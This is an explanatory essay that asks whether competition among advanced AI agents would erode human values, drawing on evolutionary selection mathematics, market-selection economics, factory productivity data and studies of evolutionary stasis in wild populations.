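# Why firms and organisms adapt slowly under strong selection, and whether advanced AI agents would adapt faster

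## The claim that competition would leave AI agents no room for other values

Several writers on the long-term future argue that competition among advanced AI agents would in time remove every trait that does not help an agent win, including traits that people value. Their reasoning borrows from evolutionary biology and market economics, and a small example shows most of it. Two companies, both run by AI agents, sell the same bookkeeping service at the same price and with the same costs. One spends 3% of its income on a free archive of old sound recordings because its owners care about them. The other spends that 3% on more computers. If each company's yearly income is 10% of its capital, and each reinvests whatever it does not give away, the second company grows by 10% a year and the first by 9.7%. The gap compounds, and if nothing else ever changes, the second company ends up with almost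 the whole market. The archive's budget keeps growing as long as the whole market can grow, and starts to fall once the companies can grow only by taking business from each other.

In this argument, selection means change in a population that happens because some types survive, grow or multiply more than others. Neither company in the example changes what it does, but the market changes as one company's share of it grows. Fitness is the rate at which a type grows or multiplies relative to its rivals, so the company with the archive is slightly less fit. Its owners may foresee that it will lose market share and close the archive. That would be individual adaptation, a change that one firm, organism or agent makes during its own life. It would also be a value-eroding adaptation, because it gives up something people value in order to compete better. Until then, slack keeps the archive open.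 Slack is resources or freedom that an agent can use for things that do not help it compete, without losing its place to a rival. Patents and loyal customers both give a company slack.

"Competitive equilibrium" has two meanings. In economics, a market is in competitive equilibrium when the price makes the quantity on offer equal to the quantity buyers want, and no single buyer or seller can move that price. In the argument about AI agents, the phrase means a state in which no available variant could grow at the expense of those already present. A wheat market can be in equilibrium in the economic sense while thrifty and wasteful farms trade side by side, but it is not in equilibrium in the second sense as long as the thrifty farms could still buy out the wasteful ones. From here on, the phrase has this second, evolutionary sense.

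### From farming to digital minds

The usual historical example is the spread of agriculture. In Assadi's account in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farming produced more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died out or took up farming, so selection and individual adaptation both spread farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than the foragers they displaced. Most people would probably have rejected that trade, but nobody in the Stone Age could make the decision for everyone.

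Assadi calls an outcome of this kind an evolutionary future, meaning one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election, does not make a future evolutionary. Competition can lead to an evolutionary future by settling into a stable state that lasts indefinitely, or by changing what the competitors want. In the second case, a later generation that manages to stop competing will still choose its future with values that competition has altered.

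The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the claim about digital minds in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined minds that hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules because the modules are cheaper. If those modules have no experiences, the economy could keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it. In a milder scenario, the minds stay conscious, but the fittest way of life is constant dull work, and play disappears.

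The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by reasoning about wages. His book *The Age of Em* is about "ems", software emulations of human brains that can do whatever a person can do. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that factories could make ems as fast as people wanted to build them. The number of ems would then grow until wages fell to near subsistence, the level at which most people in history and nearly all animals have lived, and ems would have to work most of the time.

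Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) lists fourteen such traps, from arms races to overworking to afford a house near a good school, and calls their common pattern Moloch, after an ancient god who demanded sacrifices. In one trap, rats fill an island, and those that give up art to look for food then leave slightly more young than the rest, until no artists remain.

Value erosion is the loss, through competition, of traits or practices that people value. The term comes from Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, which starts from the narrower worry that developers racing to build advanced AI have a reason to cut corners on safety. Dafoe observes that the same reasoning extends beyond safety, because intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance. Global economic competition may already be eroding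 privacy and relative equality, among other values.

### The four premises

Set out as an argument, the claim needs four premises.

1. Restraint is absent: no government, agreement or strong defensive position holds competition back.
2. Success spreads: variants that do well become more common, through growth, reproduction or imitation.
3. Values cost: some of the traits people value lower the competitive success of the agents that have them.
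4. Adjustment is fast enough: the population finishes adjusting before conditions change what succeeds.

If all four hold, the traits that reduce competitiveness are gone by the time the population reaches competitive equilibrium. If only the last one fails, competition still selects against those traits, but the equilibrium moves before the population reaches it.

Restraint has had the most attention. Assadi devotes most of the paper to ways people might stop competition, and Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss. Hanson makes the most detailed case that restraint would fail in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter about the edge of a wave of interstellar colonisation a million years from now. While the region around Earth is still growing and inventing, it can send richer and more advanced forces after colonists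 who break its rules. It loses that power once growth and invention slow down, because everyone then has the same technology, nothing travels faster than light, and colonists who are far enough ahead can ignore both threats and rewards from behind. Those at the very front then "devote few resources to luxuries", because any group that did otherwise has fallen behind. Hanson puts the chance that these assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants at 5% or more, a much more modest claim than others have made using the idea.

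Very little of that defence carries over to two bookkeeping companies on Earth, because the same tax authority can reach both. But a government does not end selection just by existing. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) points out that if a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at gaining influence over it. Any limits the government sets therefore have to work against agents who do better the more they bend those limits in their favour.

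The second premise is easiest to defend for software. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and skills, developers build new ones from the code, data and designs of old ones, and customers drop the systems that serve them badly. It is less certain whether the relevant traits persist for long enough. Hanson leaves this open, writing that the frontier analysis works only if there is "enough" stability of personality from one generation to the next, enough variety and enough generations. But little variety may be needed, because one or two colonists who want to win at any cost, and who work out the best way to do so, could supply the winning strategy for everyone who comes after.

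Dafoe assumes the third premise, that pursuing other values reduces competitiveness, and works out what follows. Alexander defends it, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz restates his argument in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019): a process that pushes hard for one thing works against everything else that uses the same resources, whether or not anyone intends it to. On this argument, the archive is at risk because it uses electricity and staff time. *On Evolved Values* goes further, arguing that in a varied and changing world, a mind that knows it wants descendants and reasons from that goal should do better than one with the mix of habits and desires that people have. Other values would then survive only as means to having descendants.

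Yet the same writers supply most of the exceptions. Alexander allows that cruelty is sometimes inefficient, since badly treated workers produce little, and that markets often compete to supply things people want, but expects neither protection to last once technology is advanced enough. Hanson grants in an afterthought that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them the pursuit of reproduction might also serve other values, though such an arrangement would be hard to keep up. A larger exception, in the frontier chapter, is that colonists well behind the front can defend a developed star system with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it. A lineage could leave a few members in such places, with a tiny share of its resources, and still keep up with the race. Hanson says selection works against that habit "only weakly", so what the settled colonists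 do with their time could be more or less arbitrary. Even a model built to leave no room for luxury therefore allows slack where defence is easy and the slack uses few resources, which might well include a 3% archive.

An agent can sometimes improve without giving anything up. A company that wastes a tenth of its budget on duplicated work can become more competitive by cutting the waste, and still keep its archive. It has to choose between the two only once it has run out of such improvements and reached what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of positions from which more of one thing always means less of another. *moloch and the pareto optimal frontier* describes agents who first move out to this frontier and then slide along it, trading away what they value for success.

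That essay is unusual in stating the fourth premise openly. It says the slide happens as long as agents approach the frontier much faster than the frontier moves. Other writers tend to present the premise as a description of the far future. Hanson assumes that after a million years of searching "technology no longer improves much", and acknowledges that this is what makes prediction possible at all. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander likewise expects a steady state with static technology once the surplus resources have gone. Assadi comes closest to treating the premise as a question, noting that rapid technical change now keeps selection from running to completion but may one day stop. A natural defence of the premise is that agents able to produce a new generation in hours would go through many generations in a short time. But those agents would also drive some of the technological change,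 so the frontier could move faster too.

The argument in the frontier chapter relies on the assumption of static technology in two ways. The assumption removes the centre's power to punish defectors, and it gives selection enough time to work. If AI agents were still inventing quickly, both parts of the argument would be weaker.

### Why so much that is uncompetitive survives

Agents today have plainly not been reduced to whatever helps them win. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's fourteen traps and finds that in most of them the predicted ruin has not happened. Employers don't often pay the bare minimum wage. Local governments pass rules that businesses dislike. Europe and Japan spent less on defence than their American ally wanted for a long time and were not overrun. Cancer cells copy themselves at the body's expense, but most people die of other causes. Foragers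 never quite vanished, and farming worked out well in the end. Assadi, who takes the claim seriously, adds that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions seem to make those countries less competitive.

In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz argues that people who despair about competition are picturing a textbook model. Perfect competition requires large numbers of buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, complete knowledge of the market, a single price, goods and equipment that anyone can move at no cost, and no limits on trade. When all these conditions hold, the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and sellers have no slack and earn no profit beyond the going return on their capital. If any one condition fails, this result need not follow. Mowshowitz agrees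 that perfect competition would destroy everything except success in the competition, but observes that "value remains. Thus competition is imperfect."

The same essay also argues that people who must always take the best short-term action stop raising children, repairing roads and defending norms. When a new threat appears, their social order collapses and another starts from the beginning. If Mowshowitz is right, part of what looks like waste is insurance, and a population without slack is not in a lasting equilibrium. This is a good reason to doubt that selection removes all slack, but a poor one to expect any particular value to survive, since the bookkeeping company could get through a bad year with a cash reserve but not with the sound archive.

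Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) answered the observation ten years before Mowshowitz made it. The essay argues that the present is a short and very odd period when people are rich enough to act on beliefs and values that bring them no advantage. Income per person has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and this cannot go on. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, while the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Meanwhile, some groups, such as the Hutterites, have far more children than their neighbours. Unless strong central control prevents it, groups like these will eventually outgrow the economy and bring incomes back down to near subsistence, where mistakes do more harm and behaviour has to fit circumstances. Until then, wealth protects people from the effects of their mistakes, and knowledge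 grows so quickly that hardly any belief seems too strange to hold. Fifteen years later, in *dreamtime drift*, Hanson found the essay's position close to a newer worry about cultural drift.

On this account, anyone who accepts the claim should expect nuclear restrictions and generous employers to survive in a rich age, which makes Mowshowitz's list a much weaker objection. But since the account explains away present conditions, they can't support the claim either, and it has to rest on assumptions about the future. Limits on the number of atoms in the galaxy have no bearing on the next hundred years. Cheap copying of the kind Hanson describes for ems could end the dream time early, however, because a population that factories can enlarge at will does not need many generations to use up a surplus.

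Mowshowitz also points out that people had much that they valued even before they escaped subsistence, which wealth cannot explain. Hanson does not really disagree. In *This is the Dream Time*, he expects the people of the far future to live near subsistence and be "basically happy". Both positions are compatible with a world in which music and friendship last as long as they help people survive or use very few resources, while commitments that use many resources and help no one survive disappear. The long history of poor societies is therefore stronger evidence against the premise that values take many resources than against the premise that adjustment is fast.

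Mowshowitz concedes that the optimism would not hold against artificial general intelligence or another very powerful optimising process, and *Perfect Competition* allows that in a static and technologically advanced future the shocks that now break up bad equilibria might cease. Neither essay explains how this would happen. A stronger optimiser would have to overcome whatever keeps competition imperfect now, including customers who cannot judge what they are buying and rivals who change the market before anyone has adjusted to it. Greater intelligence would not obviously remove the second obstacle, because rivals' inventions are themselves shocks and cleverer rivals would presumably invent more.

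## How fast selection alone can change a population

In the simplest case nobody changes what they do, and a population changes only because one type grows faster than another. Let p be the fitter type's share of the population. Its odds are p/(1 − p), the number of its members for every member of the other type. Let s be its advantage, meaning the amount by which its continuously compounded growth rate exceeds its rival's. Each period multiplies the odds by e^s, so the logarithm of the odds rises by s:

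ln(odds after t periods) = ln(odds at the start) + s × t

To grow from 1% of the population to 99%, a type has to raise its odds from 1/99 to 99, which adds 2 × ln 99, or about 9.2, to its log odds. If its advantage is s per period, this takes 9.2/s periods, which is 460 years for an advantage of 2% a year but only 18 periods for an advantage of 50%. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, derives the same rule from numbers of offspring. If two types multiply by g1 and g2 each generation, the ratio between them grows like (g1/g2)^t, so s is the logarithm of g1/g2. The two bookkeeping companies multiply by 1.10 and 1.097 a year, so s is about 0.0027. If they start out equal, the company without the archive needs almost 1,700 years to reach 99% of the market.

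| Advantage s per year | From 1% to 99% | From one in a million to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0027 (the bookkeeping companies) | 3,400 years | 6,700 years |
| 0.02 | 460 years | 920 years |
| 0.1 | 92 years | 184 years |
| 0.5 | 18 years | 37 years |

Starting out rare adds little to the time a type needs to spread. A type that begins as one in a million takes twice as long to reach 99% as one that begins at 1%, which fits Hanson's remark that one or two determined colonists could be enough. The size of the advantage and the length of each period matter far more. If customers could copy or drop a piece of software every day, software with a 50% daily advantage would go from 1% to 99% in under three weeks.

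When the number of children varies by chance, s depends on whether members of a type share the same luck. Samuelson compares two types whose members each have either one child or two, with equal chances. In the first type, members' outcomes are independent, so the type as a whole multiplies by 1.5 each generation. In the second, all members have two children in good years and one in bad years, so over the long run the type multiplies by only √2, or about 1.41, each generation. Both types average the same number of children, but the first has an advantage of 0.059 and needs about 156 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. A type whose members all have four children in good years and none in bad years has a higher average, but it dies out in the first bad year. When members share risk, the type with the highest average logarithm of growth wins, and this is often a cautious type.

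The formula also holds s constant, but a type's advantage may shrink as it spreads. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models disciplined traders who profit from the mistakes of traders relying on habit and emotion. As disciplined traders become more common, fewer mistakes are left to exploit, and their liquidity makes careless trading cheaper. In the paper's numerical example, their advantage is 0.6 − 1.6x, where x is their share of the market. It reaches zero at x = 0.375, and the market settles there from any mixed starting point. Cheaper computing would raise the share of disciplined traders, but in this example the others disappear only if disciplined trading becomes cheaper than careless trading by 0.6 or more. If each type mainly harms the other, the same point becomes a threshold, and disciplined traders take the whole market if their share starts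 above it and disappear if it starts below.

Zhang chose these numbers for illustration and has not tested the model on market data. Still, the model shows that the claim about value erosion depends on the assumption that giving up a value remains advantageous after most rivals have given it up too. That assumption could be false for the sound archive, because once every other company has closed its own, the last archive might attract customers who can't find one elsewhere.

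### How selection uses up variation

Most real populations have many types, and people usually care about some trait other than fitness. The Price equation, named after George Price, covers this case. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as background to a model of AI systems that design their successors. Let f be the factor by which a type multiplies in one period, z any measurable trait, and z′ the average value of that trait among a parent's offspring. With bars for population averages, the change in the average trait over one period is

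z̄(next) − z̄(now) = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + average of (z′ − z)

where the average on the right weights each parent by its number of offspring. The covariance measures selection. It is positive if members with more of the trait also multiply faster, negative if they multiply more slowly, and zero if the trait has no connection with fitness. The last term collects every difference between parents and offspring, whether it comes from mutation, careless copying or deliberate redesign. If "offspring" means the same firm a year later, individual adaptation belongs there too. The breeder's equation, which biologists use to forecast how a trait will respond to selection, is a special case.

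Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection follows if the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exactly like their parents. The last term is then zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

f̄(next) − f̄(now) = Var(f)/f̄

Average fitness therefore rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, and never falls. With two types the variance is p(1 − p)(f1 − f2)², which is largest when the types are equally common and falls to zero as one of them takes over. For the bookkeeping companies, the average growth factor rises by about two millionths a year while they are the same size, and by less than a tenth of a millionth once the thriftier company has 99% of the market. Selection stops when no variation is left, even if a far better way of keeping books is conceivable, because it can only change the proportions of the types already present. After that, the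 pace of adaptation depends on how quickly new variants appear.

New variants can also keep a population's average fitness below that of its best type. Most mutations in organisms are harmful, so they lower average fitness while selection raises it. When a type sits on a narrow fitness peak, small changes in its traits make many of its descendants much less fit. A type on a lower but broader peak loses less this way. In Harris's formula the loss compounds with the number of traits. Suppose fitness depends on a hundred traits and the typical copying error in each is a tenth of the peak's width. The population then grows at less than 1% of the rate possible at the top of the peak, and a population on a peak twice as wide would outgrow it even if that peak were only a tenth as high. Harris cites experiments with viruses in support. Exact copies of a program would lose nothing this way, so this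 obstacle affects software less than organisms.

### A target that moves

Selection takes time, and what succeeds may change in the meantime. Suppose that each period the best practice, measured on some scale, moves by v, and the population then closes a fraction r of the gap. If the gap is L before one adjustment, it is (1 − r)L + v before the next. The gap stops changing when these are equal, at L = v/r, and this steady gap is the adaptation lag. If the best practice moves by one unit a year and the population closes a tenth of the gap each year, the lag is ten units, so the population's behaviour suits the conditions of about ten years earlier.

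Doubling both v and r leaves the lag unchanged. Agents that adapt faster than people therefore get closer to the optimum only if their adaptation speeds up by more than the changes they are adapting to. The formula treats r as fixed, but Fisher's theorem is a reason to doubt that, because it ties the rate of adaptation to the variation in the population. A population that has used up its variation cannot close any of the gap by selection, and it falls further behind until new variants appear.

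In a related argument about institutions, Assadi claims that rapid technical change prevents selective sweeps, in which one advantageous type spreads through a whole population, when practices are advantageous at one level of technology but not at others. The arithmetic supports this. An advantage of s per year that lasts T years adds s × T to the log odds, so a sweep from 1% to 99% needs s × T to reach 9.2. If a practice has an advantage of 2% a year under a technology that lasts thirty years, it grows from 1% of the population to 1.8%, or from half to 65%, before conditions change.

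Assadi warns that the protection ends if invention stops. In the lag formula, v then falls to zero and the gap starts to close. If a tenth of the remaining gap closes each year, nine-tenths of the original gap is gone within 22 years.

This argument applies only to practices whose advantage comes and goes with the technology. An archive that costs 3% of income under every technology puts a company at a disadvantage in every period, and the losses add up however often the technology changes. But the luck that comes with rapid change can obscure such a small handicap. If shocks make the growth rates of the two bookkeeping companies differ by ten percentage points in a typical year, in either direction, the effect of luck grows with the square root of time, while the effect of the archive grows in proportion to time. The archive's total effect then takes more than 1,300 years to match that of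 luck. By then, one of the companies would probably have taken most of the market for reasons unrelated to archives.

### Whether markets select for profit

Economists have argued about selection since the 1950s. Critics of the standard theory of the firm said that managers lack the information and tools to work out which decision earns the most. Armen Alchian (1950), Stephen Enke (1951) and Milton Friedman (1953) answered that managers don't need to. According to *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), Friedman argued that a business that happens to maximise profit will prosper and expand, while one that does not will lose resources and need outside money to survive. Economists could then predict behaviour as if every firm maximised profit. Alchian made a weaker claim, that a firm can survive on any positive profit, even one it owes to luck or imitation.

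Sidney Winter objected that this leaves out inheritance. A firm that happened to make the best decision last year will gain ground over time only if something, such as a habit or routine, makes it likely to decide well again. A profitable firm also need not expand. Tjalling Koopmans had already complained that if natural selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should build their theories on selection itself. In 1971 Winter tried to make the selection argument precise with a model of how firms innovate, grow and die.

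In 1999 work that Blume and Easley summarise, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner defined a profit maximiser as a firm that pays its owners the largest expected stream of dividends, with later dividends counting for less. In an uncertain world, such a firm will almost certainly fail eventually, because money paid to owners is no longer available to cover later losses. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting for ever. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the old firms still in business will be ones that did not maximise profit. So even where selection works, it may favour growth and caution over profit, and the claim about AI agents needs to specify which of these selection would favour.

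The best-developed theory concerns investors rather than firms. Suppose two investors bet every year on an event whose true probability is 50%. One believes it is 50%, the other believes it is 60%, and each splits their stake between the two outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. The logarithm of the ratio of the better-informed investor's wealth to the other's rises by an average of 0.0204 a year. This rate is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler distance, between the truth and the mistaken belief, and it corresponds to s. The better-informed investor needs about 450 years to go from 1% of their joint wealth to 99%. If the other investor believes 55%, s falls to 0.005 and the change takes about 1,800 years. Halving an error cuts the selection against it to about a quarter, so markets eliminate large errors much sooner than small ones.

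Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that selection favors accurate beliefs in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event. Under their conditions, investors' survival depends only on their beliefs and patience, not on their taste for risk. Their later survey combines beliefs and patience in a survival index, which is the logarithm of an investor's discount factor (the weight put on next year relative to this year) minus the relative entropy of the investor's beliefs. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. In the betting example, an investor who believes 60% can make up for the error with a discount factor about 2% higher, such as 0.98 against 0.96, so the market may end up with a patient investor who is wrong.

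In incomplete markets the result can fail altogether. If nobody sells a claim on the event that two investors disagree about, the one who is wrong never loses money betting on it. A needlessly fearful investor may also save more than a well-informed one and grow richer. Short lives have a similar effect. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market where new investors keep entering and those with accurate beliefs die before they can profit from them. In that model, the richest people at any moment are those whose bold bets happened to pay off. Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2017) study investors who keep fixed shares of their wealth in each asset, and find that those with different beliefs normally coexist in the long run.

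In *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, Hanson (2003) applied the theorem for complete markets to the far future. Hanson wrote that if selection determines what our descendants believe and want, the result suggests they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and give future consumption as much weight as present consumption. This prediction depends on the theorem's conditions, including complete markets. Real markets lack claims on most of what will matter to a firm in twenty years, so beliefs about these things may go untested for a long time.

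### How long mistaken investors last

Even where the theorem holds, it describes only the eventual outcome. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) put realistic values into a model in which some investors misjudge the economy's growth rate. When all investors have identical preferences, the mistaken ones eventually disappear, but Yan found the process "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate the market.

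Easley and Yang's *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* reports similar results for investors who feel losses more keenly than gains. After a hundred years, these investors still have, on average, more than half their initial share of wealth. That implies a disadvantage of roughly 1% a year or less, and a 2% difference in patience is enough to reverse it. Their influence on prices fades much sooner than their wealth because they choose to stay out of the stock market, so others set its prices. A type of investor can therefore lose its effect on an economy long before selection removes it. The same might happen to companies that keep a costly value but withdraw from the markets where it hurts them most.

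Selection can also be quick. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) models investors who choose among many assets instead of one. An investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, equivalent to a disadvantage of about 12% a year. This is consistent with Yan's slower single-asset result, because small mistakes accumulate across a portfolio of many assets. The speed of selection therefore depends on how many separate decisions expose a weakness as well as on how bad the weakness is. Agents that compete in thousands of small transactions a day would face much more selection pressure of this kind than firms that make a few large decisions a year.

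The competitors may also be learning. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of investment algorithm that compete in the same market. A Bayesian algorithm starts with a list of possible models of the market and shifts its money towards those that predict well. A no-regret algorithm has no such list but is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. An algorithm's regret is its shortfall from that strategy, and the difference between two algorithms' regrets equals the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio. The Bayesian algorithm drives the no-regret algorithm out of the market if its list is finite and includes the true model, even when the no-regret algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of time.

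Such a victory can take a very long time. If one algorithm's regret stays bounded while the other's grows as half the logarithm of the number of rounds, the loser's relative wealth falls as one over the square root of that number. It takes about 10,000 rounds to reach a hundredth and a million to reach a thousandth. If the true model is missing from the Bayesian's list, even by a tiny margin, the Bayesian vanishes instead. Its victory also depends on the market staying the same, because a single shift in conditions can hurt it badly once it has nearly ruled out the model that becomes true. Easley and colleagues fix this by keeping a little weight on every model, which slows the final stage of learning. A population that has adapted perfectly to one environment is in a similar position when the environment changes.

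### Productivity gaps between factories

Competition removes inefficient firms slowly enough that factories making the same thing differ widely in productivity. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) gives saw blades as an example of such an industry. In China and India, the average ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles is above five to one.

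Syverson (2004) used American data from the 1977 manufacturing census, but later figures give no sign that the productivity gap is closing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes data on the spread within American manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Retail Sector Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP) Released* extends the series to retail. Statistics Netherlands' *Productivity dispersion manufacturing, 1978-2016* found that productivity differences between Dutch manufacturers grew over that period, at a similar pace before and after 2000.

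Part of the gap comes from measurement. These studies define productivity as the output that measured inputs don't explain, so a plant with better-trained workers or newer machines can look more efficient than it is. Most studies also measure output by sales, and a firm with little competition can raise its sales by raising its prices. But correcting for prices widens the gap, because efficient plants tend to charge less. Measurement is unlikely to explain all of a twofold difference.

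Selection does act on these differences. More productive plants are more likely to survive, a finding Syverson calls robust in nearly every country and period studied. Along the lines of the Price equation, an industry's productivity growth can be divided into a part from productive plants gaining market share from the others and a part from change inside plants, with new plants counted separately. According to Syverson's survey, business moving towards more productive plants plays a substantial role in this growth, both among existing plants and through entry and exit. Competition therefore changes industries as the theory predicts, but the productivity differences between plants persist.

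One likely reason is that a plant's lead does not last, which is Winter's missing inheritance. Economists find that between 60% and 80% of a plant's productivity lead or shortfall carries over from one year to the next, so half of it is gone in about one and a half to three years. If a lead lets a plant grow 10% faster than its rivals in the first year, and this advantage fades along with the lead, it adds between 0.25 and 0.5 to the log odds over the plant's whole life, while a sweep needs 9.2. Measurement errors make leads look shorter-lived than they are, so the true figure is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for selection alone to complete a sweep.

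New firms also keep replacing the variation that selection removes. In *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested whether a burst of new firms first widens the productivity gaps in an industry, as the entrants try different methods, and whether a shakeout then narrows the gaps and raises productivity. They found support for this pattern, especially in high-tech industries. Selection is fastest in those industries, but the methods it acts on are only a few years old, and the next burst of entry can widen the gaps again before the weaker plants have closed.

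## Why wild populations under strong selection often stay the same

Plant and animal breeders use a short formula to forecast how fast selection will change a trait. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average trait value of the parents, counting each parent once for every offspring, minus the average of the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose the heritability of beak length in some bird is 0.3, and the birds that breed have beaks half a standard deviation longer than average. The next generation's beaks should then be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations longer on average. If this went on for twenty generations, the average would rise by three standard deviations, to a length that only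 about one in 740 of the original birds reached.

The formula follows from the Price equation if offspring keep a fraction h² of their parents' difference from the average. Selection moves the average by S, imperfect inheritance reverses (1 − h²)S of that, and h²S remains. Breeders have changed populations greatly this way. In laboratory fruit flies, bristle count rose by 13 to 19 standard deviations in 75 to 90 generations, and in maize, oil yield and other traits rose by 8 to 27 standard deviations in 70 generations (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025, *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*). Such experiments typically remove 80% to 95% of each generation and then restore the population to its old size.

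### The missing response

Wild populations are much harder to predict. Merilä, Sheldon and Kruuk (2001), in *Explaining stasis*, found "remarkably few" cases in which biologists had watched a natural population evolve, although many populations had heritable variation and strong selection on particular traits. Biologists call this mismatch the stasis paradox. The few responses that matched expectations covered a single generation. Pujol, Blanchet and colleagues (2018), in *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild*, still described a lack of response as the norm in long-term studies, even those with 10 to 70 years of records. When populations did change in ways that suited their surroundings, only a third of cases involved genetic change.

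Some of the paradox probably comes from measurement. Relatives share nests and territories as well as genes, which can make a trait look more heritable than it is, and most estimates have wide margins of error. Biologists also tend to invoke the paradox after a predicted change has failed to appear, which can exaggerate how common it is, as Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026) note in *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*. But *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* found that birth dates in a red deer population did evolve about as fast as the breeder's equation predicted, though the match may be partly luck.

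Biologists can also miss evolution by looking at too few traits. Strickland and colleagues followed eight traits in a population of threespine stickleback, a small fish (discussed in Bonnet 2024, *Joining forces to push past paradoxes*). Genetic change shifted some feeding traits by as much as 25% of their average in ten generations. Other traits showed no detectable change, and one changed and then reverted. A study of one trait, or one that compared only the first and last years, could easily have found no change.

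### Misleading and changeable selection

Animals with a trait may leave more offspring even if the trait contributes little to their success. A young animal that finds plenty of food may grow large and also survive the winter, so large animals leave more offspring even if size does nothing for them. Svensson (2023) stresses that selection acts on bodies and behaviour whatever their genetic basis, and that the evolutionary response is a separate process. If food accounted for 0.4 of the 0.5 standard deviations in the beak example, and an advantage of long beaks for only 0.1, the response would be 0.03 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.15. *Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017) reports a more extreme case in a wild rodent population. Heavier animals had higher fitness, yet the population was adapting by evolving a lower body mass.

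Biologists can avoid this error by replacing h²S with the genetic covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which leaves out any covariance caused by food or weather. Estimating it requires good pedigrees and fitness records. Biologists also can't tell from it whether selection is acting on beak length or on some unmeasured trait that depends on the same genes.

Selection may also be real but change direction. If long beaks help in dry years and hurt equally in wet ones, average beak length rises by 0.15 in a dry year and falls by 0.15 in a wet one, so an even mix of years leaves it where it started. James Stroud and colleagues (2023) looked for such reversals in a community of four species of anole lizard, marking hundreds of lizards and checking over several years which had survived. According to co-author Brian Langerhans in North Carolina State University's *How Does Constant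 Evolution Keep Species Stable?*, the traits that helped a lizard survive varied from year to year, but over the whole period selection favoured lizards close to the average for their species. A study of Darwin's finches published at about the same time reached a very similar conclusion.

A biologist who studied such a population for one year might well report strong selection in one direction. But chance can look like selection that changes from year to year, because in a small population the survivors will differ from the dead in some respect every year. Evans and colleagues tested for this in great tits and found that selection on the number of eggs per clutch varied no more between years than chance alone would produce.

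### Gains that something else cancels

Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, tested whether wild populations have the capacity to adapt. They measured genetic variance in fitness, which combines the effects of every trait that affects survival or reproduction, and expressed fitness relative to each population's average. They used family trees and lifetime offspring counts for 249,430 animals, including the many that died young. The animals came from 19 bird and mammal populations that researchers had followed for 11 to 63 years.

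The median genetic variance in fitness was 0.10 and the average was 0.185, with a 95% credible interval from 0.088 to 0.303. Earlier estimates had a median about a quarter as large and an average about half as large. The evidence for this variance was clear in roughly half of the populations. By Fisher's theorem, a median of 0.10 means that selection was raising average fitness by at least 10% per generation in half of the 19 populations. Over ten generations, a 10% gain per generation would multiply the average number of offspring by 2.6 and make a population grow extremely fast, but none of the populations grew like that. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that harmful mutations, genes from immigrants or a worsening environment cancelled the gains from selection.

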